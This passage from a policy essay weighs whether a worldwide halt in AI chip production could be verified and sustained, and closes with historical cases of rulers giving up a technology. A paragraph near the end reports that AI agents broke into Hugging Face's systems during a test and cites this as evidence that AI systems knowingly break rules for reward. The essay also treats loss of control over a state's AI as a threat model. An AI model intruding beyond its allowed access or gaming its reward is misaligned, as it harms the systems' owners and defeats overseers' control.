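T = ln(500) / ln(a)

years. This comes to about 5.7 years at threefold progress and 3.5 years at sixfold. At MIRI's rates for catching up it would be between 1.5 and 2.2 years.

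*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests testing models on a broad set of tasks and adjusting the limit whenever one reaches a given score with less compute than the previous record. This would let regulators keep up with progress they can see, but a developer with a secret method would still be ahead of them.

### Whether progress would continue without new chips

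All these calculations assume that algorithms would improve as fast during a halt as they did before it, but no experience supports this. According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, the compute used to train the top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years, or about 4.5-fold a year. Researchers found today's methods while their hardware was growing at that pace, so we cannot tell from the record how much they would have found with a fixed number of chips, let alone a shrinking one.

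They would probably have found less, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. The same is true of other laboratories. During a halt, experiments would also compete with paying customers for chips. OpenAI's customers already used about half of its compute in 2025, a larger share than the year before.

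Some improvements also help only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested important innovations of the period on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain, and other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of ten. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models. Its advantage over its predecessor grows with compute.

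If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of what looks like algorithmic progress depends on hardware growth and would stop when that growth stopped. Their result also suggests that small developers gain much less than threefold a year, so a low limit on training runs might last longer than 5.7 years.

Matthew Barnett, by contrast, believes that algorithmic progress comes mostly from small-scale work. A halt in production would also leave existing clusters in place. According to Epoch AI, a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. Researchers could therefore keep testing ideas at today's scale for years, though not at a hundred times that scale. They could also use existing AI models to write code and analyse results. Most likely, a halt in production alone would slow algorithmic progress gradually, and a halt combined with strict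 limits on training would slow it immediately.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI and his coauthors Scher and Abecassis think that the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet. If so, they write, a moratorium on chip production might delay such AI "by decades", even if nobody controlled the existing chips or restricted research on algorithms.

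If chips have a five-year half-life and algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute would grow about 200 million times in twenty years by the formula. The claim would then hold only if dangerous AI needed more than 200 million times the effective compute that exists at the start. If algorithms improved by only 30% a year, effective compute would grow twelvefold in twenty years, and the claim would be quite plausible. It therefore depends on the halt slowing algorithmic progress to a small fraction of its present speed. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the plan's effectiveness depends on how soon governments adopt it. In July 2025 they expected AI compute to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. The first forecast requires growth of a little over threefold a year, and the stock has since grown at about that rate or slightly slower.

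### Whether falling prices would undo a ban

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett bases part of his case against a long pause on the price of computation, which has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban raised the cost of producing hardware by 1,000%, he writes, continued hardware progress might bring costs back to their old level in only a decade, and people around the world could then train advanced AI despite the ban.

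A rise of 1,000% makes hardware eleven times as expensive. If its price halves every h years, it returns to the old level after

T = h · log₂(11) ≈ 3.5 h

years, which is about 7 years for a halving time of two years and about 10 for three. AI chips give a similar answer. They have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate an elevenfold increase would disappear in about nine years. The arithmetic is sound.

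But hardware gets cheaper because manufacturers improve their processes and learn from making chips in enormous numbers, and a production halt would stop both. An illegal producer would learn slowly because it would make few chips. On an experience curve where each doubling of output cuts unit cost by 20%, a producer that started at eleven times the normal cost would need almost eleven doublings to reach the normal cost. It would have to make about 1,700 times as many chips as in its first production run.

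Barnett's argument works better against a leaky ban, or one that covers only AI chips. If factories kept improving processors for phones and games consoles, people could build AI clusters from those, and these would get cheaper every year even if they never performed as well as clusters of AI chips. Under a complete halt, the price of computing would more likely rise, because buyers would compete for a shrinking stock of chips. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, even though manufacturers were selling more chips than ever.

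Better algorithms could still lead to the result Barnett expects. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a developer can afford that capability with chips at eleven times the price after little more than two years, even if hardware doesn't improve. If algorithms become 30% more efficient each year, this takes about nine years. High prices alone would therefore keep advanced AI out of reach for long only if algorithms were improving slowly.

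### Why a fab is hard to hide

Someone might also break a halt by making chips in secret, but a fab's size and its need for power and water are hard to hide. *Slowing Moore's Law* gives figures for several Intel plants. Fab 11X has 400,000 square feet (about 37,000 square metres) of clean rooms. Fabs can contain more than 40 miles of pipes for ultrapure water, and one drew 55 to 65 megawatts, about as much as 50,000 American homes. To build Fab 42, Intel planned to move 875,000 cubic yards of earth and use 45,000 tons of steel. The work would take about 10.5 million hours, or more than 5,000 people working full-time for a year.

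These are older plants built to supply a world market, and a state that wanted chips only for its own AI project might build something smaller. It would still need specialised machines, very pure chemicals, a steady supply of spare parts, and experienced engineers. Few companies sell the machines, and most of their customers are well known. ASML produces a few dozen EUV machines a year. Controlling EUV machines would not be enough, because SMIC makes AI chips without them. The older equipment it uses is far more common, but it also needs parts and servicing, and a producer that cannot buy these openly has to get them another way.

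Barnett and colleagues rate the technical readiness of methods that inspectors could use. They give the highest rating to watching for the construction of new fabs and confirming that a known fab has shut down. Satellite images and electricity monitoring would help with both. Controls on equipment and materials and inspections of working fabs get a medium rating because they would take significant effort to put into practice. Tracking devices built into chips get a low rating because nobody has a working prototype.

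These are preliminary judgements by people who want governments to be able to halt AI, but the order makes sense. Satellite images show whether a fab is being built, and an idle fab uses much less electricity than a working one. A complete halt is therefore easier to verify than a cap on output or a ban on AI chips alone, which would require inspectors inside the fabs. Rival governments could check a complete halt without trusting each other's inspectors.

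Al Ramiah and colleagues would also trace important materials and record who holds each chip from the factory onwards. These records can expose a secret project through its purchases, even if nobody has found the building. They cover only goods that enter the system, so chips and machines sold before it began would need a separate search.

The years needed to build a fab also give other countries time to find it. If they have a 50% chance of noticing a secret fab each year, and it takes five years to build and bring into production, they have about a 3% chance (0.5^5) of missing it the whole time. The real chance of missing it would be higher, because whatever hid the site in the first year would probably still hide it in the second.

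Existing chips are much easier to hide than fabs. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's AI compute. Trade statistics are consistent with this, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If 660,000 H100s were in one place, they could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 22 days. The smuggled chips are probably spread among many owners, who could not easily train a model together. Even so, they got past export controls that the United States was trying to enforce.

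The rest of the stock is easier to find. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so inspectors would know whom to ask about those chips. The remaining 29%, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, belonged to everyone else.

### Breakout time

The idea of breakout time comes from nuclear diplomacy. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to notice a violation and respond. An agreement on AI would need a similar margin. It can prevent a breakout only if

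detection time + response time < breakout time.

How long a state would need depends on what it starts with. The last estimate in the table below comes from Scher and colleagues, and the others are rough guesses.

| What the state has | What it still has to do | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| A large stock of working AI chips | Train a model | Weeks or months |
| Idle fabs, with staff and supplies | Restart them, make and install chips, train | One or two years |
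| No fab, but access to machines | Build a fab, then all of the above | Five years or more |
| No fab, and nobody left who makes the machines | Rebuild the supply chain first | A decade or more |

A production halt does not lengthen breakout time for a state in the first row. With 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 145 days. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the same chips could produce an equally good model in little more than five days after three years. If inspectors needed a month to notice the violation and governments another month to act, they could stop the run at the start of the halt, but three years later it would finish long before they acted.

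The United States and China are both in the first row. With a five-year half-life, it would take almost 17 years for nine tenths of their chips to fail, so for most of that time a halt in production would do little to stop either country from breaking out. To lengthen breakout time sooner, governments would have to monitor or destroy the existing chips.

Closing the fabs matters more for countries that have few chips, and its effect on them grows with time. An idle fab becomes harder to restart each year, as machines deteriorate, suppliers close and engineers find other work. A state that began a halt in the second row could end up in the third or fourth even if nobody destroyed a machine. This would slow down cheating, but it would also delay governments that wanted to end the halt lawfully.

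## Whether states would agree to a halt and keep to it

Inspectors can report a secret fab or an illegal training run, but governments must decide whether to act on the report and whether to keep their own fabs closed. Matthew Barnett doubts that anything short of a world government could make them do both for decades. Others reply that governments might keep to a halt out of self-interest if they believed superintelligence would destroy them too.

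### Barnett's argument

Barnett sees three routes to an indefinite ban, but in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* he also argues that countries would sooner or later break one. He reasons in five steps:

1. AI can do the work of people, so a country that broke the ban would in effect gain a huge new workforce. Within a decade it might be richer than the rest of the world combined.
2. States cannot stop each other from giving in to much smaller temptations, as tax havens show.
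3. To last more than a few decades, a ban would therefore need very strong international coordination, and probably a world government. Creating one might mean war with countries that refused to join.
4. Training AI keeps getting cheaper, so private groups and eventually individuals could break the ban as well.
5. The world government would then have to watch individuals, and would become a police state.

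Barnett admits that the conclusion is uncertain, because it depends on how well humanity can coordinate.

The first step requires extraordinary growth. A country with 1% of world output would have to grow by more than 60% a year to overtake the rest of the world combined in ten years, if the others grew by 3%. The United States, with about a quarter of world output, would need about 15%. No country has sustained growth close to 60% for a decade, but past economies couldn't add workers by copying them, as an economy with advanced AI could. During a production halt, those copies would have to run on existing chips. A small country with few chips might train a powerful model but be unable to run enough copies to transform its economy. The United States and China have the most chips, so they would have the most to gain from breaking a halt.

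Barnett draws a comparison with tax havens, where countries fail to act on a shared interest. Governments would collect more tax from capital if they all kept their rates high, but a country that sets a low rate attracts capital from the others. Tax havens have survived several international attempts to get rid of them, and the reward for developing AI in defiance of a ban would be far larger than the gain from setting a low tax rate.

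However, a country can become a tax haven with little more than a law and some banks, but to make AI chips it needs machines that very few companies sell. Tax havens also cost other countries only money, and those countries' own companies often use them. If the great powers thought an illegal AI project might kill their citizens, they would presumably try much harder to stop it. So the comparison is good evidence that states will not enforce a ban they care about only moderately.

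How soon the fourth step matters depends on how fast algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, their limit on unmonitored clusters would reach home computers in about four years. If efficiency rose by only 30% a year, this would take 15 to 19 years. A halt could last more than ten years before anyone had to choose between ending it and monitoring private homes, but only if algorithmic progress slowed sharply.

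### The danger of the enforcement itself

Barnett illustrates the police state with a passage from Nick Bostrom's essay on the vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some future technology could make mass destruction so easy that civilisation would survive only with much stronger policing and global governance. In Bostrom's vignette, everyone must wear a "freedom tag" around the neck at all times, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Computers analyse the recordings as they arrive. If they detect something suspicious, a "freedom officer" in a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed and can speak to the wearer or send an inspector, the police or a drone. Under a ban on AI, the officers would look for people training models at home.

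Barnett says that the damage to institutions and culture might outlast the ban. He points out that people in eastern Germany still vote for socialist politicians more often than people in the west, decades after reunification. Nora Belrose goes further, and her view implies that even a pause that worked could be worse than no pause. She thinks the institutions needed to enforce a worldwide pause would make permanent global tyranny more likely, and that such a tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's future for good.

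Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system that centralises AI hardware and tracks researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence could leave one to ten people with unrivalled power. They also point out that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities, restricts the publication of nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance.

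This is a good reply to someone who thinks the alternative to a halt is an unregulated race to superintelligence. It is weaker against Barnett, who expects every relevant country to regulate AI and to hold people liable for the harm it causes, even without a long pause. He says he would prefer a police state to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but in 2023 he did not think the evidence came close to showing that one was imminent.

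Scher and colleagues also want to prevent the fourth step. Their ban on algorithm research should make it unnecessary to monitor consumer computers, which they write might be impossible and would in any case be morally undesirable. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and place auditors in selected organisations.

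Watching tens of thousands of specialists is very different from putting a tag on eight billion people. But members would also have to outlaw teaching or publishing banned research, even abroad, so Barnett's worry about free speech remains. Members would also have to watch more people if useful discoveries came from outside the present field. Whether a ban leads to mass surveillance therefore depends largely on whether a few thousand people account for most of the progress.

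### When breaking a halt does not pay

A country that breaks a ban might lose control of the AI it builds, rather than get rich as Barnett assumes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers for a state that races: a rival may overtake it, the race may lead to war, and its own AI may escape human control even if the state wins.

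*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If so, a rival has a strong reason to go to war before it loses the race, and a rational state should also fear a machine that powerful. The paper concludes that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that nobody raced and races only because it expects the other to.

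Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. Their paper has not been through peer review, and two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model has two states, and each can either race or pause. For each state there are three possible outcomes:

- It builds superintelligence safely, which is worth 1.
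- Its rival does so safely, which is worth 1 − W. W is the winner's advantage, and at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- Whoever wins loses control, which costs both states C.

Under Roussel and colleagues' main assumptions, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while a state that pauses and wins has none. But racing makes a state more likely to win. Two equally capable states each have a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice, and if only one races, its chance rises to 82%.

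Suppose that W = 1 and both states pause. Each can then expect 0.5. If one of them breaks the pause, it can expect 0.82 · (0.85 − 0.15C). The two values are equal when C is about 1.6, so neither state gains by breaking the pause if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. In general, a state keeps to a mutual pause if

C ≥ (W / r) · (1 − e^(−r/σ)) · q − 1,

where r is the 15% risk, q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and σ is a measure of technological uncertainty, which Roussel and colleagues set at 0.1 in their main case. A second formula gives the cost at which a state would pause even while its rival raced. Together they give these thresholds:

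| Situation | C needed to keep a mutual pause | C needed to pause while the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal states, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| State that is ahead (73% chance of winning) | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| State that is behind (27% chance of winning) | 2.8 | 13.4 |

If the states are equal and the winner takes all, both race when C is below 1.6, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. When C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. Between those values, each state wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, which they call Trust. A fourth situation, Subversion, can arise when one state is far ahead. The leader is frightened enough to pause, but the other state sees a chance to overtake it and races.

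The state that is behind in AI is harder to persuade to pause, because it has less to lose by cutting corners on safety. If China is behind, its government would have to fear a loss of control considerably more than the American government does before both would keep to a pause.

A pause is easier to keep if winning the race to AGI brings a smaller advantage. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner could dominate the losers, and Rendall and colleagues report the view that spies could soon wipe out any lead. Leonard Dung coauthored both works and the Roussel paper, so their agreement is not independent support.

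The thresholds look low, since most people would consider human extinction more than 1.6 times as bad as losing a technological race. But Roussel and colleagues assume that both governments know the risk and the harm, and leave differences in belief to later work. They base the 15% on surveys in which AI researchers estimated how likely advanced AI was to turn out very badly. The researchers did not estimate how much of that risk comes from racing, which is the quantity the model uses.

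The result depends heavily on how large a leader believes the risk is. Suppose a leader expects the same gain in speed from racing but puts the chance of losing control at r instead of 15%. With equal states and W = 1, the leader keeps a mutual pause only if C is at least roughly 0.39 / r − 1. That threshold is 2.9 for a leader who believes in a 10% risk and 38 for one who believes in a 1% risk. A leader who thinks superintelligence is science fiction never keeps the pause. A leader who gives extinction an enormous weight would still pause at a 1% risk, but Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss a danger they have never experienced.

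A pause in the model also differs from a halt in chip production, because states that pause keep developing AI safely until one of them wins. Suppose instead that nobody can win during a halt, that a state which breaks it is certain to win, and that both governments value the present situation halfway between victory and defeat. Keeping the halt is then worth 0.5 and breaking it is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so the halt holds if C is at least 2.3. Self-interest can therefore support a halt too, though governments would need to fear a loss of control somewhat more than they would for a pause.

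Roussel and colleagues argue that this fear is growing. They cite the 2023 open letter, a poll that year in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and includes an executive order by Joe Biden that Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language version of the argument from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, they concede that investment and political rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing.

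### A coalition of rivals

Even if the United States and China both had reason to stop, they would need other countries to stop too. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They therefore want the two governments to lead a coalition that nearly every state would join.

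In a separate essay, MIRI explains how the coalition would attract countries that stay outside it. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with the cost of monitoring. Outsiders would get no AI chips or chip-making machines, and members could refuse to import their AI services. MIRI also lists ways the agreement could fail.

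| What could go wrong | What MIRI proposes |
|---|---|
| A state outside the agreement tries to build superintelligence | Cut off its chips, then sanctions, and sabotage or force if necessary |
| A member hides a project in a country that has not joined | Shared intelligence, protection for whistleblowers, inspections at 24 hours' notice |
| AI researchers move to countries outside | Discourage travel, threaten arrest, pay for jobs in safer research |
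| Outsiders improve chips or algorithms | Press them to stop, and lower the limits on compute |
| Cheaper foreign competitors lead companies to lobby against joining | Ban imports of the competitors' AI services |
| Small countries cannot afford the monitoring | Let the founding members do most of it |
| A state thinks it can reach superintelligence before anyone stops it | Detect the project early and disrupt it |

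Most of these remedies rely on the coalition being much stronger than the offender. That is realistic for a small country without fabs, but not for the United States or China, which each have nuclear weapons and a large stock of chips. MIRI accepts that if either broke the agreement, other states with their own hardware might give up on it and join the race. Scher and colleagues add that fear of secret projects alone could tempt leaders to do the same. In Roussel's terms, the American and Chinese governments would be in the Trust situation, where suspicion can be as damaging as a violation.

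In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir of Deakin University argues that a pause would fail because it would require each government to give up an advantage without knowing whether its rivals were doing the same. Inspectors could count centrifuges under nuclear agreements, but AI depends on data, algorithms and talent spread across the world. He prefers rules that benefit a country even if its rivals ignore them, such as a requirement that a human approve any use of lethal force.

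Amir is largely right about algorithms and trained models, which nobody can count, but he is less convincing about chips. An idle fab is easy to recognise, so governments would need less trust for a production halt than for most other restrictions on AI. They would still have to trust each other about existing chips, which a government would use if it tried to race ahead in AI.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) looks for precedents in wartime alliances between enemies rather than in arms control. Britain and the Soviet Union fought Germany together, the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran were on the same side against Islamic State in Iraq. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual output. MIRI argues that leaders would accept the cost of stopping superintelligence and work with a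 rival if they feared it as wartime leaders feared Hitler.

These examples suggest that enemies can form alliances, but that the alliances don't last long. By the dates MIRI gives, none of its seven alliances lasted more than ten years, and three lasted about two. MIRI itself observes that coalitions last only as long as the threat. The allies in these examples could see the enemy's army, and most of them could stop once they had beaten it. A coalition against superintelligence could never stop. If it succeeded, its members would see nothing happen year after year, and might start to doubt that the halt was worth continuing.

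### Whether any society can choose its technology

In 2025 Barnett took a stronger view than he had in 2023. He and his co-founders at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, argued that no society can steer the course of technology for long. Inventors have often made the same discovery independently at about the same time, which suggests that a discovery will come once the earlier ones it depends on have been made. The founders argued that any country that then refuses to use it will lose out to its competitors. Barnett's co-founders are Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose estimate of algorithmic progress he had cited in 2023.

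The three founders of Mechanize have a commercial interest in concluding that advanced AI is inevitable, but that does not make them wrong. Their conclusion is also consistent with Barnett's earlier estimate of a 10% to 50% chance that regulation would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, because a technology that is inevitable over a century can still arrive decades late. Even if they are right, a halt in chip production could last fifteen or twenty years before it failed.

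The argument from independent discovery also fits algorithms better than chips. If one researcher keeps a good idea secret, another may have it next year. But ASML still has no rival in EUV lithography, despite China's efforts. Someone else would probably have developed EUV eventually without ASML, but perhaps much later.

Opponents of the Mechanize view also question whether competition must keep the AI race going. In *The Coalition*, MIRI denies that AI progress is inevitable and proposes that all the leading competitors stop together. Roussel's model shows how this could work, because competition pushes states towards a technology only while they expect to gain from it. Amir sides with Mechanize. He thinks fear and competition have already ensured that the AI race will continue, and cites SMIC's progress under American export controls. But the controls were aimed at China, whose government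 had strong reasons to resist them. SMIC's progress is therefore poor evidence of what China would do under an agreement that it had helped to write and that bound the United States equally.

### Where governments stood in autumn 2026

American policy still treats AI as a race. President Trump, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, says "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insists that the United States will stay ahead of China. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence first. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called in August 2026 for measures to speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals.

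It is less clear that China is racing towards the same goal. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. A commenter on *The Selfish Moratorium* thinks the Chinese government is more interested in spreading cheap AI models through industry. If they are right, American fears of a race could help to start one, since China would have to respond if the United States rushed to build superintelligence. China might also give up less by agreeing not to build it. But a halt in chip production would hurt China's industrial plans, so it might accept a limit on training and still refuse to close its fabs.

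In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which is still far from an agreement to stop anything. MIRI sets out a gradual path to its treaty. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, tell each other about their most capable systems and give notice of large training runs. Only then would they negotiate limits that inspectors could verify. A dialogue could lead to the early steps, but talks could also go on for years without reaching the later ones.

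Some AI companies and some of their employees have called for the industry to pace its development. According to Amir, Anthropic has argued that companies and governments may need to agree in advance on ways to slow or stop development when AI systems pass certain thresholds. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July the AI Futures Project, a research group known for a bleak forecast published in 2025, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. That pause would last about fourteen years but have a fixed end.

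The companies' calls to slow down matter because the companies would bear much of the burden, and because the calls weaken the claim that the whole industry opposes restraint. But a company can support slower development of the most powerful models and still want more chips to serve its customers. Closing the fabs would hurt these companies far more than delaying their next model would.

A government can also act quickly if it wants to. Amir reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, which it could do only by switching them off for everyone. Anthropic said that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability behind the concern. The episode shows that a government has considerable power over a company on its own territory, but that using this power against one company achieves little if others continue.

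Public opinion would probably allow a stricter policy. Roussel and colleagues cite polls in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, cites a February 2026 Pew poll in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, though an AI agent collected the numbers for the essay. The pollsters did not ask whether people would accept a shortage of chips.

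MIRI expects that political will could appear suddenly, for instance after a crisis or a near miss. In July 2026 there was a serious incident, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the break-in as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. Two months after the break-in, the United States and China had agreed to talk, but neither had moved towards closing a fab. It would probably take a much more frightening incident to produce a halt.

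An agreement that states reached out of fear would then have to last after the fear faded. Americans elect a president at least twice in any ten years, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such domestic politics. If, for illustration, each of the two governments had a 5% chance of abandoning a halt in any given year, independently of the other, the halt would have about a 36% chance of lasting ten years (0.95^20). The yearly risk might be lower while the memory of a disaster was fresh, and higher once improved algorithms had made the remaining chips more valuable.

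## Technologies given up by rulers: Ming voyages and Tokugawa firearms

Ten years is short compared with the two cases that people most often cite to show that a government can stop a technology, though the usual accounts of both are partly wrong. *Slowing Moore's Law* uses both in a single sentence, as evidence that even a dramatic and accessible technology can decline if the political will is strong enough. The first is China's Ming dynasty, which sent enormous fleets across the Indian Ocean in the early fifteenth century and then stopped paying for them, while private shipbuilders carried on. The second is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. They took over a country full of guns, and the Japanese never gave those guns up, although many writers believe that the shoguns got rid of them.

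### The Ming voyages

Between 1405 and 1433, the admiral Zheng He led seven voyages to Southeast Asia and India, and the later ones went on to Arabia and East Africa. The first fleet carried more than 27,000 people. According to the dynasty's official history, the largest ships were about 135 metres long, although many historians doubt that a wooden ship of that length could have survived the open sea. The fleets mostly followed routes that merchants already knew. They were meant to display the power of the Yongle emperor, who had seized the throne from his nephew, and to bring back foreign envoys with tribute.

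The emperor paid for the voyages, so an emperor could end them by refusing to pay. Yongle's son stopped them when he took the throne in 1424. Yongle's grandson allowed one more, which returned in 1433, and no later Ming emperor sent another. Civil officials had long objected to the expense and to the influence of the palace eunuchs, such as Zheng He, who ran the fleets. The dynasty also had to pay for a war in Vietnam, a new capital in Beijing and the defence of its northern border against the Mongols, who captured an emperor in 1449. Ships were no help against the Mongols, and the state needed fewer seagoing ships once the restored Grand Canal could carry grain to the north.

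Some shipbuilding skill probably disappeared with the great ships. An official who compiled a record of the Nanjing shipyard in 1553 reportedly could no longer find the ships' dimensions.

The Ming maritime ban was a separate policy from the ending of the voyages, though people often confuse the two. The first Ming emperor forbade private overseas trade in 1371, more than thirty years before Zheng He first sailed, and left foreign trade to official tribute missions. The ban and the voyages therefore coexisted for decades. The ban was meant to control the coast and its merchants, and had little to do with technology.

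The Ming ban on private overseas trade worked badly. Families on the south-eastern coast depended on trade and carried on illegally, often with the protection of powerful neighbours. When the government cracked down in the late 1540s, many smugglers turned to piracy. A large share of those the authorities called Japanese pirates were Chinese. In 1567 the court partly gave in and licensed private merchants to sail from one port in Fujian to most foreign countries, though not to Japan. Dozens of Chinese junks a year were soon carrying silk to Manila and returning with American silver.

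Popular accounts add that by 1500 anyone who built a ship with more than two masts faced the death penalty. Even if that was the law, people in China still knew how to build ships and assemble fleets. In 1661 Zheng Chenggong, a warlord whose family had made its fortune in trade and piracy, took about 25,000 soldiers to Taiwan in several hundred ships and drove out the Dutch East India Company. His army was almost as large as Zheng He's first expedition.

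The imperial fleet disappeared for good because the court, its only customer, no longer wanted it. Private trade survived a ban that lasted 196 years, at least on paper, because thousands of people made their living from it. A government that cancelled its own superintelligence project would be acting roughly as the Ming court did after 1433. A halt in chip production would be more like the ban of 1371, since private companies make AI chips and sell them to many buyers. But AI chips are much harder to make than junks, which carpenters could build on almost any beach, so Ming smuggling is a better guide to what would happen to existing chips than to whether anyone could make new ones.

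### How the Tokugawa controlled guns

Guns spread through Japan during a century of civil war. *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a page from Japan's tourism ministry (MLIT), gives the traditional account, in which Portuguese traders landed on the island of Tanegashima in 1543 and the local lord bought two of their matchlock guns and told a swordsmith to copy them. Some historians think traders and pirates had already brought guns from Southeast Asia. Within a few years of the Portuguese landing, smiths in several towns were making matchlocks, and when Japan invaded Korea in 1592, about 30% of its troops were gunners.

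The Tokugawa won the civil war but had to rule through more than two hundred lords, some of them former enemies, who kept their own armies. In 1607 the shogunate authorised gun production only in Nagahama, the district that includes the gunmaking village of Kunitomo. It forbade the smiths there to travel to other provinces, teach their methods to outsiders or sell a gun without reporting it. It later paid them a stipend whether or not they made any guns, so that they would not be tempted to sell illegally. The lords had to spend much of their time in Edo, now Tokyo, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. Guards on the main roads searched Edo-bound travellers for guns.

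The port of Sakai kept making guns despite the 1607 order, but under close supervision. According to the historian 藪田 (2023), in *堺の刃物鍛冶と鉄炮鍛冶*, its smiths agreed in 1696 to report orders for large guns to the magistrate immediately and orders for smaller guns monthly. The threshold between the two was a bullet weight of about 38 grams. MIRI's draft agreement sets a similar reporting threshold for training runs.

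Sakai's smiths made 3,883 guns in 1653. By the 1690s they received fewer than 500 orders a year, including repairs. Between 70 and 100 smiths worked there at the time, so each averaged at most about five to seven orders a year.

### Perrin's account and its critics

The belief that Japan abandoned guns comes largely from *Giving Up the Gun*, a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Perrin argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637 and that the country became almost entirely gun-free. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, suggests that his account appealed to people who dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons. In the American gun debate, supporters of gun control have since cited the story as a success, while opponents reply that only a dictatorship could have done it.

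Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s. So have historians elsewhere, among whom Enomoto names David Howell. Their main evidence is that officials kept finding guns in the villages.

| Place | Year | Guns in villages |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the Kumamoto domain | 1634 | 1,630 |
| Parts of the Kumamoto domain | 1641 | 2,173 |
| Matsumoto domain | 1687 | More than 1,000, against 200 held by its warriors |
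| Shiiba mountain | 1745 | 436, among 955 households |
| Shiiba mountain | 1836 | 586 |

Perrin's supporters often point to the "sword hunt" of 1588, in which Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who ruled before the Tokugawa, ordered villagers to hand over their weapons. The order mentions guns, but Enomoto explains that officials mainly wanted the swords, because they wanted only warriors to carry them. Even a rebellion did not lead to permanent disarmament. After the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, the local lord took 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor gave them back in 1639.

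Villagers used guns to hunt and to scare boars and deer away from crops. They needed a licence, and the village decided who could be trusted with one. Officials in Matsumoto inspected 1,040 guns, confiscated 500, and listed only 14 of the rest as meant for self-defence. Villagers almost never used their guns against the authorities, even in revolts. Enomoto attributes this to severe punishment and to an informal understanding that lords and villagers would not shoot at each other.

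The warriors kept their guns as well. Schools of marksmanship multiplied, and lords displayed guns in processions and used them on ceremonial hunts. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, concludes that guns ranged from tools to symbols of rank, depending on who owned them. Estimates of the number in circulation run from 150,000 to 200,000, and the true figure may be higher.

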